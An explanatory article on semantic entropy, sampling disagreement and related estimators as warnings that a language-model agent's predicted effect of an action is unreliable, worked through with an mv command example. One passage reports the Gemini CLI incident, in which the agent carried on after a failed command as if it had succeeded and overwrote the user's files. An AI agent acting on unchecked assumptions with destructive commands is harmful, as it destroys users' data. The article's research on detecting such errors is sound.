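# Semantic entropy and sampling disagreement as signs that a language model's outcome prediction is unreliable

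## What is an outcome prediction, and what does sampling it many times show?

Sampling disagreement is how much a language model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Researchers treat it as a sign of uncertainty because scattered answers suggest that the model does not strongly favour any one of them. Semantic entropy refines this measure by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* that most work on such measures has used single questions with single answers. The measures also apply to an outcome prediction, which is a model's statement of what will follow from a given action in a given state.

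Outcome predictions matter mainly for agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as shell commands, mouse clicks or calls to a booking system. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so it is useful to predict their outcomes before the agent acts. The predictions come from a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The world model may be the same language model that chooses the actions, given a different prompt, or a separately trained model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a text-based world model as a conditional text generator that takes a system prompt, the interaction history and the agent's current action, and produces the next observation. It covers seven domains, including terminals, web pages, Android phones and calls to outside tools.

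In one prompt from *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), written for the simulated text environment ScienceWorld, the model plays the role of a world model. It receives the task, the history, the current observation and the action just taken, and is told to reason step by step and then predict the next observation. Agents use such predictions to choose or revise their actions, so a wrong prediction can change what the agent does. In a design that *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) credits to Chae and colleagues (2025), the world model predicts the next observation for each of several candidate actions, a separate value model scores those predictions, and the agent executes the candidate with the best score. In another design, the agent drafts one action, reads the predicted result and revises the draft.

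*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) states the target formally. Let $s$ be the current state, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes next. The environment first moves to some new state $s'$, with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and then shows the agent an observation, with probability $\Omega(o \mid s')$. Written as a sum over the possible new states, the true probability of observing $o$ is

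$$P(o \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \Omega(o \mid s').$$

A language model receives $c(s)$, a text description of the state, rather than $s$ itself, and draws its answer from its own distribution $\pi_\theta(o \mid c(s), a)$. The description may omit a fact that decides the outcome, and the model may predict badly even from a complete description. Repeated sampling shows the shape of the model's distribution but does not directly show the environment's.

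### One command with three possible effects

Suppose an agent in a Unix shell proposes the command `mv report.txt archive` to put away a finished report. The effect depends on what `archive` is. Under *mv*, The Open Group's standard for this command on Unix-like systems, the file moves to `archive/report.txt` if `archive` is an existing directory. If nothing has that name, the command renames the file to `archive`. If `archive` is an ordinary file, the report replaces it and the old contents are lost.

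Few safeguards prevent that replacement. The standard requires a confirmation prompt if the user adds the option `-i`, or if the existing file is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal. An agent that runs commands through a script may meet neither condition. GNU's *mv*, the manual for the version common on Linux, describes the same default, an option that prevents overwriting (`-n`), and one that keeps a backup (`-b`).

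Before running the command, the agent samples ten predictions of its effect from its world model. The prompt contains the command but no listing of the directory. The predictions in this invented example are as follows.

| What `archive` is | Effect of the command | Votes | Two of the wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A directory | The file moves into it | 5 | "report.txt will be inside archive"; "The new path is archive/report.txt" |
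| Nothing has that name | The file gets a new name | 3 | "This renames report.txt to archive"; "You will have a file called archive and no report.txt" |
| A file | The report overwrites it | 2 | "The report replaces archive"; "The old contents of archive disappear" |

The agreement share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, is 5/10, or 0.5.

A similar real case involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates it to 21 July 2025. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the product manager Anuraag Gupta had asked the agent to move the contents of a directory into a new subdirectory. The command to create the subdirectory failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination does not exist,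 so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until a single file remained. The account is Gupta's own. It illustrates how a false belief about a folder can lead to lost files, but it doesn't show whether repeated predictions would have disagreed beforehand.

### Why one prompt gives several answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws a token at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting $T$:

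$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely token. If three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Each token depends on the ones before it, so drawing "moves" rather than "renames" early on can commit the whole answer to one outcome.

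Lowering the temperature generally makes the samples agree more without adding any information about the file system, so agreement shares from different temperatures are not comparable. The 5–3–2 split is also only a rough estimate of what the model would produce over thousands of draws, because ten samples are few. If the model's true probability of predicting the directory outcome were exactly one half, ten samples would contain between three and seven such predictions about 89 per cent of the time.

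### Four causes of a split

*Wording* is the most superficial cause of disagreement. All ten answers may differ as strings but describe only three outcomes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which differ as text but count as one answer when compared by meaning. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may describe the same state as a person to the right of a table in one answer and a table to the left of the person in the next. Grouping answers by meaning removes this cause. An agent can also group them by consequence, using a decision-relevant equivalence. For example, if only data loss matters, moving and renaming may count as the same outcome.

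A split can also come from either of two defects in the prompt, *ambiguity* or *missing state*. An ambiguous prompt has more than one reading, so more than one answer is correct. For example, "archive" in "What happens if I archive the report?" can mean moving the report into a folder or compressing it. A prompt with missing state is clear but omits a fact about the environment that decides the outcome. The `mv` prompt is an example. The standard fixes what the command does in each case, but the model can't tell which case holds, so it may be quite reasonable for its answers to spread over three outcomes. Agents often face missing state because, as Oh and colleagues set out in their formal model, part of the environment's state sits in databases and file systems that the agent can reach only through its tools.

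Even a perfect model's sampled answers would differ when the outcome depends on chance. Deng and colleagues use a task in which one stock pays a profit of 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so a model that sampled outcomes in the right proportions would correctly split about six to four. Chance can also affect file commands. According to a copy of the GNU manual at manpagez, another process may create the destination as a directory before `mv` acts, and a file meant to be renamed then ends up inside that directory. Chance also causes problems for planners that allow only for the model's own variability. When Deng and colleagues made each action in a block-stacking task fail with probability 0.2, the performance of several language-model methods dropped markedly. That experiment measured success at the task, not whether disagreement revealed wrong predictions.

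The remaining cause is the model's *ignorance*. If the prompt does include a directory listing showing that `archive` is an ordinary file, only one outcome is correct, and two of the ten samples predict it. The other eight are wrong, whether because the model misread the listing or because it has learned the behavior of `mv` poorly.

The vote is 5–3–2 in all of these situations, but the sensible response depends on the cause. If state is missing, it makes sense to check the directory, and if the cause is ambiguity, to ask the user. If the outcome depends on chance, the plan should work with either result. If the model lacks knowledge, it can consult documentation or do a trial run on a copy.

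### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians sort uncertainty into two kinds that cut across this list. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. Both need a measure of spread, and the usual one is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities $p_k$ it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

which gives 0 bits when all samples agree, 1 bit for an even split between two outcomes, and about 1.49 bits for 5–3–2.

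Lin and colleagues give the standard decomposition. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model, and imagine many models that all fit the training data. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer $y$ to prompt $x$. On the right, the expected entropy within each model is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information $I$, which measures how far the models differ from one another, is the epistemic part. For example, if every model gives a fair coin a probability of one half of landing heads, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. Suppose instead that the coin has the same face on both sides, and half of the models give heads a probability of 1 while the other half give tails a probability of 1. The total is still 1 bit, but all of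 it is epistemic, because seeing either side of the coin would remove it.

An agent normally has one model. With a single $\theta$ the mutual information is zero by construction, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, the formula assigns all the uncertainty to noise, even when the real cause is missing knowledge. Sampling one model ten times therefore cannot by itself separate noise from missing knowledge. Missing state also fits this division poorly. The model cannot work out from the `mv` prompt what `archive` is, so for the model the uncertainty is irreducible, but the agent can remove it by running `ls`. Deng and colleagues similarly note that partial observation can make a deterministic environment behave like a random one.

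### Measures of a good warning

A disagreement score is more useful the more reliably it is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two wrong predictions have entropies of 1.49 and 0.72, and three right ones have 0, 0.47 and 0.88. The wrong prediction has the higher entropy in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

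Calibration is the match between stated or computed probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.8, 80 of them should come true. The confidence may be an agreement share, a stated confidence (a probability of being right that the model writes out when asked) or a token likelihood (the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer). Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share that were right. If 75 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 are right, and 55 of another 100 at 0.6, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05 and the error is 0.10. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and result, so a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 on a correct prediction and 0.64 on a wrong one.

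A score can be well calibrated and still not help an agent choose which predictions to trust. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, as Lin and colleagues note of constant predictors in general. But the score's AUROC is 0.5, because it doesn't rank correct predictions above incorrect ones.

In selective prediction, the agent uses the ranking to act only on low-uncertainty answers. Coverage is the share of answers it acts on. Suppose 25 of 100 predictions are wrong. If the agent acts on the 60 with the lowest entropy, and 6 of those are wrong, coverage is 60 per cent and the error rate among the predictions it acts on falls from 25 to 10 per cent. A gate is the rule that determines whether the agent acts or instead checks, asks or stops.

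### From choosing an answer to doubting one

Agreement among samples first became popular as a way to pick an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on arithmetic and commonsense problems. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding to 74.4 per cent. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, tend to reach the same answer more than incorrect ones do.

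Researchers soon applied voting to world models. RAP, a planning method that Deng and colleagues describe, queries its world model several times about an action and takes the most frequent outcome as the next state. Applied to the `mv` votes, this rule would put the report inside the `archive` folder, and the plan would continue from there with no record of the five samples that predicted something else.

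Those discarded votes can serve as a warning. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the final answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested low consistency as a sign of low confidence. Later researchers sampled mainly to get this warning. Among the work that Lin and colleagues survey, Manakul and colleagues (2023) used consistency among samples to detect fabricated claims, and Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) measured uncertainty over the meanings of answers rather than their exact wording.

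The correlation on GSM8K was measured on arithmetic, which is a favourable case. A well-posed sum has one correct answer, the prompt contains everything needed to find it, and chance plays no part. A parser that extracts the final number removes differences in wording. Of the four causes of a split, that leaves mostly the model's own failings, so a split suggests that the answer is unreliable. Wrong answers to a sum can also be spread over many numbers, whereas the `mv` command has only three plausible effects, so wrong samples can easily agree on one of them. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, which is called a self-consistent error, there is no disagreement to warn of it. Wang and colleagues limited the method to problems with a fixed set of answers, and wrote that open-ended text would need a good measure of whether two answers agree.

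When an agent's ten forecasts of a command's effect split five, three and two, results from mathematics problems give it a reason for caution. The effect also depends on a fact the agent has not checked. Is its most common forecast more likely to be wrong than one on which all ten samples agree?

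## How is semantic entropy computed?

To compare a five–three–two split with unanimous agreement, an agent needs a measure of how much the samples differ in meaning, regardless of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They and most of the researchers who later refined it tested it on question answering. None of the accuracy figures in this section come from outcome predictions.

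### Sample, group, sum

The language model answers the same prompt $M$ times, with only the random seed changing. A program then groups the answers that share a meaning, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and computes the entropy of the totals.

Two answers count as equivalent and go in the same group only if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the report replaces archive" entails "archive changes", but not the reverse, so they belong in different groups. Kuhn and colleagues check each direction with a version of DeBERTa-large trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. This language model is much smaller than the ones that write the answers. They put the question in front of each answer because an answer like "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own.

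The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, and the answer joins a group it matches in both directions or starts a new group if there is no match. Comparing with one member is enough if matching is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Ten answers need at most 45 pairwise comparisons, and fewer when they fall into a few large groups.

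In the `mv` example, "report.txt will be inside archive" starts the first group and "The new path is archive/report.txt" joins it. "This renames report.txt to archive" starts the second group, and the first prediction of an overwrite starts the third. If each of the ten wordings counted as a separate outcome with probability 0.1, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Over the three meanings it is

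$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats},$$

which is the same quantity as the 1.49 bits given earlier. More than half of the apparent disagreement was only wording. The score belongs to the prompt and not to any one answer, so the five predictions of a move and the two of an overwrite all carry the same 1.03.

### Likelihoods, counts and answer length

This calculation treats the samples as equal votes. If the software also reports token probabilities, the program can weight each answer by how likely the model was to write it. The probability of an answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the answers that express it:

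$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x).$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Combining the first two into a single meaning with probability 0.9 reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

These sums run over everything the model could possibly write, so in practice researchers estimate them from the sampled answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, add up the likelihoods in each observed group $C_i$ and divide by the total over all observed groups:

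$$\hat{P}(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde{P}(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j} \sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde{P}(s \mid x)}.$$

Farquhar and colleagues' count-based version, discrete semantic entropy, replaces this fraction with the share of samples in the group, $\hat{P}(C_i \mid x) = n_i / M$. The `mv` calculation above uses this version. It needs only the text of the answers, and they found that it performed about as well as the weighted version.

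The tilde on $\tilde{P}$ marks length normalisation. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers look unlikely even when the model is sure of each word. If every token has probability 0.8, an answer of 5 tokens has probability 0.33 and one of 15 tokens has 0.035. Without a correction, the short wording would get about nine times the weight of the long one. Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean of the $N$ token probabilities,

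$$\tilde{P}(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right),$$

which is 0.8 for both answers. If both belong to one group they add up to 1.6, which cannot be a probability, and this is why the estimator divides by the total. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has some practical success but little theoretical justification. When Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, ran the weighted estimator with and without it, they found it difficult to say which version was better.

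Papers also use the name "semantic entropy" for slightly different formulas, so their scores may differ even when the answers are the same. The estimator in Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 paper averages $-\log P$ over the groups, counting each group once, which gives 1.17 for the `mv` shares instead of 1.03. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) averages over the samples, so larger groups count for more, and leaves out the length normalisation and the division by the total.

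### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of openly available models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the sampled answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so much of the signal there came from grouping the answers by meaning, but the count reached only 0.66 on CoQA.

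Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording, 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The gap of about 0.10 between the two entropies is the best evidence that grouping by meaning helps with sentence-length answers.

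Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method detects what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The researchers exclude systematic failures of reasoning and mistakes that a model has learned from bad data and repeats every time. Their AUROC still counts every wrong answer, including the repeated ones that the method cannot catch, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

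Farquhar and colleagues' test also differs from an agent's situation because they withheld the passages that come with some of the datasets. Models that could read the passages made too few mistakes to study. An agent that has just listed a directory has the relevant text in its prompt, so its remaining errors may be of a different kind, and the 0.790 may not carry over.

### What ten samples miss

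Entropy estimated from $K$ samples can't exceed $\log K$, which it reaches when every sample has a different meaning. The maximum is therefore 2.30 nats for ten samples and 1.61 nats for five, however many outcomes the model assigns probability to.

Even below the ceiling, the count-based estimate tends to be too low. If the model's true probabilities for the three `mv` outcomes were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy would be 1.03 nats, but estimates from ten samples would average about 0.92. The shortfall grows when there are more outcomes than the sample can cover. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured it on five models, using the likelihood-weighted entropy of 100 samples as the true value. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have many acceptable answers, the count-based estimate from ten samples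 had a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04.

For an agent, the more serious problem is that a rare outcome may never appear in the samples. If the model gives an overwrite a 5 per cent probability, ten samples will miss it about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10}$). The agent would need 59 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an unlikely but harmful outcome is absent, even from the model's own distribution.

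McCabe and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next sample will have a new meaning as the fraction of samples whose meaning occurred only once. For votes of 6–2–1–1, that is 2/10. McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with a measure of similarity between answers, then adjust the entropy for the outcomes that are probably missing. On BioASQ, this reduced the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83. But in a 5–3–2 vote no meaning occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero even if a fourth outcome is possible.

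McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, and that those with little bias may vary a lot from one sample to the next. In simulations with ten draws from each of 72 distributions, their own estimator had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible outcomes than draws. When they used a variant of it to detect wrong answers from language models, it came third among the methods they compared. A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect wrong answers better, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change that order. But the bias is largest for prompts with many possible outcomes, so it most lowers the scores that should be highest.

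### Bayesian and evidential estimators

Ciosek and colleagues treat the unknown probabilities of the meanings as something to hold beliefs about. They start from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread belief over sets of probabilities, and update it with the votes. If there are $K$ possible meanings with vote counts $c_j$ out of $M$, and a constant $\alpha$ represents the votes that each meaning is credited with beforehand, the expected entropy is

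$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(A + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{A}\, \psi(\alpha + c_j + 1), \qquad A = K\alpha + M,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

With $K = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$, this estimate gives 0.47 nats when all ten samples agree, whereas the count-based estimate gives zero, as if the outcome were certain. For the 5–3–2 vote, this estimate gives 0.99 nats, or 1.14 if we allow for a fourth, unseen outcome.

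The number of meanings, $K$, is rarely known in advance, so Ciosek and colleagues average over several values of $K$, weighted by how often each occurred in 200 training prompts. They also use token probabilities to set a lower bound on the probability of each meaning, equal to the total probability of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If one sampled answer has probability 0.95, that sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. They also estimate the variance of the entropy estimate, so the program can stop sampling early on easy prompts and continue on hard ones.

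On four question-answering datasets and three models, the adaptive version needed on average 59 per cent as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. With a fixed number of samples, the advantage was largest when that number was small. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the adaptive version raised the AUROC from 0.670 to 0.737 with two samples per prompt, and from 0.734 to 0.763 with five. To get the same benefit for shell commands, an agent would need training prompts about shell commands, because the usual number of possible outcomes may differ from the usual number of possible answers to a trivia question.

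*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evidential estimator to address a problem with dividing by the total in the weighted formula. Its example uses five sampled answers to a question about a coronation. The answers account for 80 per cent of the model's probability in one scenario and 40 per cent in the other, in the same proportions. After the division, the groups have shares of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 in both scenarios, so semantic entropy is 1.55 bits in both, although far more probability lies outside the sample in the second.

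Their method keeps the missing probability and assigns it to the set of all possible meanings, including one for "something else". It then divides each set's probability evenly among its members and calculates the entropy. The two scenarios now have entropies of 1.83 and 2.20 bits. Similarly, because the vague answer "Queen Elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another queen of that name, the method assigns its probability to a set containing both possibilities.

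Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments on four datasets and ten models, with five samples per question. Their score beat each of seven alternatives in significantly more than half of the experiments, but the gains were often small. For Llama-2-7b on TriviaQA, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832. The method also requires token probabilities and, as they acknowledge, short answers. Any particular long sentence is improbable, so with long answers nearly all the probability counts as unobserved. A world model that describes the effect of `mv` in full sentences would therefore get a high uncertainty score almost regardless of what it predicted. Length normalisation doesn't fix this, because the normalised values no longer add up to one.

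### Simpler scores

The agreement share takes less computation but doesn't reflect how the minority votes are distributed. A 5–5 vote and a 5–1–1–1–1–1 vote both have an agreement share of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.50 nats. An agent has two outcomes to plan for after the first vote and six after the second.

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the entailment model by extracting a short final answer from each sample, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and taking the entropy of those answers, which it calls answer instability. The paper tests four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 130 prompts, with five samples each. The AUROC was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o figure is imprecise because that model made few errors. Five samples can split in only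 seven ways, and the wrong answers centred on an entropy of about 0.5, the value for a 4–1 split, so often the only sign of an error was one sample that differed from the other four.

Arana and colleagues conclude that answer instability does as well as semantic entropy on structured tasks. But their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after tidying the format, which they call functionally equivalent to answer instability, so the comparison is weak evidence about grouping by entailment. Their highest result by task was an AUROC of 0.963 on prompts such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array with exactly 3 items". This result is also less informative, because the "answer" they extracted for these prompts was whether the output obeyed the instruction. The score therefore used the correctness check itself, which an agent does not have when it predicts an outcome. On multiple-choice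 and arithmetic questions, the AUROCs were 0.656 and 0.680.

Extraction suits outcome predictions with a fixed format, such as an exit code or the path where a file will end up. Free descriptions need a comparison of whole texts, and some scores make it without forming groups. Kuhn and colleagues included one as a baseline, which averages the overlap in word sequences over all pairs of answers. A more elaborate score, which McCabe and colleagues describe, treats the answers as points in a network, with links weighted by the probability of entailment. It then computes

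$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_i),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how it is connected. If the answers form three cleanly separated groups, the score is 3, and partial links between the groups give values in between. Two further methods, Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, also use degrees of similarity. They had reported better detection than semantic entropy, though McCabe and colleagues point out that they are harder to interpret and require more settings to choose.

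SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check (Manakul and colleagues, 2023), measures how well the other samples support one main answer. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, describe a version based on n-grams, which are short runs of words. It uses the samples to estimate the probability of each part of the main answer, averages the negative logarithms, and converts the average $\bar{L}$ into a score of $1 - e^{-\bar{L}}$. By this formula a higher score means less support, although their text says the opposite. If each part has an estimated probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5.

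Unlike semantic entropy, such a score can differ between a majority and a minority prediction from the same prompt. Its weakness is that wording doesn't reliably indicate the predicted effect. For example, "The report replaces archive" and "archive replaces the report" contain the same words but predict the loss of different files.

### When the grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy depends on the entailment model to group answers correctly by meaning. In the `mv` example, one grouping mistake can change the score by a third or more.

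| Grouping of the ten predictions | Votes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Three meanings, correctly separated | 5–3–2 | 1.03 |
| The "moves into it" group split in two | 3–2–3–2 | 1.37 |
| "Moves into it" merged with "gets a new name" | 8–2 | 0.50 |
| Every wording separate | ten single votes | 2.30 |

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 short generated answers by hand and found that the entailment check was right 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found few cases on TriviaQA in which equivalence was not transitive. The standard grouping put an average of about 0.01 mismatched pairs per question into the same group.

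Numbers cause trouble even in short answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment models often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as the same answer, which creates extra groups. The remedy is to convert all numbers to digits before grouping. Dates cause a similar problem. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Predictions about software are full of file sizes, line counts, port numbers and timestamps, so an agent may see many such false alarms. It would be worse if the entailment model treated "deletes 3 files" and "deletes 30 files" as equivalent, because the score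 would then miss a real disagreement.

Vague predictions are hard to group. "The report will no longer be at its old path" follows from all three `mv` outcomes but implies none of them, so under two-way entailment it counts as a fourth meaning. For a different task, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that groups two answers together if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under that rule, the vague prediction would join whichever group the program checked first.

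Long descriptions of a state can make the score too high or too low. Two predicted terminal screens may differ only in a timestamp on the last of ten lines, yet strict two-way entailment treats them as different in meaning. If every sample has some such difference, the score reaches its maximum even if the predictions agree on everything important. Truncation has the opposite effect. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits each pair of texts to 100 tokens in total in its runs on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and cuts the longer text first. This does little harm to brief answers. But with two predicted web pages of 300 tokens each, the entailment model would receive only about the first 50 tokens of each, so any difference further down would not affect the score.

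Farquhar and colleagues handled long texts by splitting them into factual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 claims and labelled them by hand, finding 45 false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim. An agent could divide a predicted state in the same way, into questions such as whether `archive` still has its old contents, but it would then have to choose which questions matter for its decision.

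## When do two predicted outcomes count as the same?

Semantic entropy treats two predictions as the same if each entails the other. This rule suits short answers to factual questions, but it can be too fine or too coarse for an agent deciding whether to run a command.

Suppose the agent asks what a folder will contain after a command. One sample lists `notes.txt` before `report.txt`, and another reverses the order. Comparing the text would count these as different outcomes, and an entailment model might too, although the order rarely affects what the agent should do next. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a more extreme case. A model is certain of an answer and can give many facts that each justify it, but every sample mentions a different one. Few of the samples entail one another, so semantic entropy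 is as high as if the model were completely uncertain of the answer.

Suppose one sample reads "The command moves the reports into the archive" and another reads "The command moves the reports into the archive, replacing last year's copy". The second entails the first but is not entailed by it, so a strict test should separate them. The looser rule Farquhar and colleagues used for one of their tasks would merge them, because neither contradicts the other. In a long, fluent summary, an entailment model may also miss the short clause about the overwritten copy. Even when the test separates the two predictions, entropy gives the loss of that copy no more weight than a disagreement about the folder's size.

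### Uncertainty as expected loss

Wang and Holmes start from what a mistake costs. They assume a similarity score $S(y', y; I)$ that measures how useful the answer $y'$ to prompt $I$ would be if $y$ were the correct one. The loss $r$ is the negative of that score. They take the model's own distribution $p_M$ as the best available belief about the correct answer, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best single answer:

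$$R(I) = \min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid I)}\big[r(y', y; I)\big].$$

Statisticians call this the minimum Bayes risk. To estimate it, a program computes each candidate answer's average loss over the samples, treating each sample as if it were the truth, and keeps the lowest average.

Several familiar measures are special cases of the minimum Bayes risk. If the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, the minimum Bayes risk is the variance. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) shows that if the answers are labels and every mismatch has a loss of 1, the best answer is the most common one and the risk is one minus the agreement share. For the 5–3–2 split over the effects of `mv`, the risk is 0.5.

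Semantic entropy fits the same formula if the "answer" is a set of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability $q_c$ to each group of outcomes $c$ and pays $-\log q_c$ when the true outcome falls in that group. If the samples have shares $p_c$, the expected payment is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log q_c = H(p) + \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The last sum is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$, so the lowest expected loss is $H(p)$, the semantic entropy. This loss suits a forecaster who only has to report honest probabilities. It depends only on the probability assigned to the true group, so an overwritten file and a renamed one give the same loss if they were assigned the same probability.

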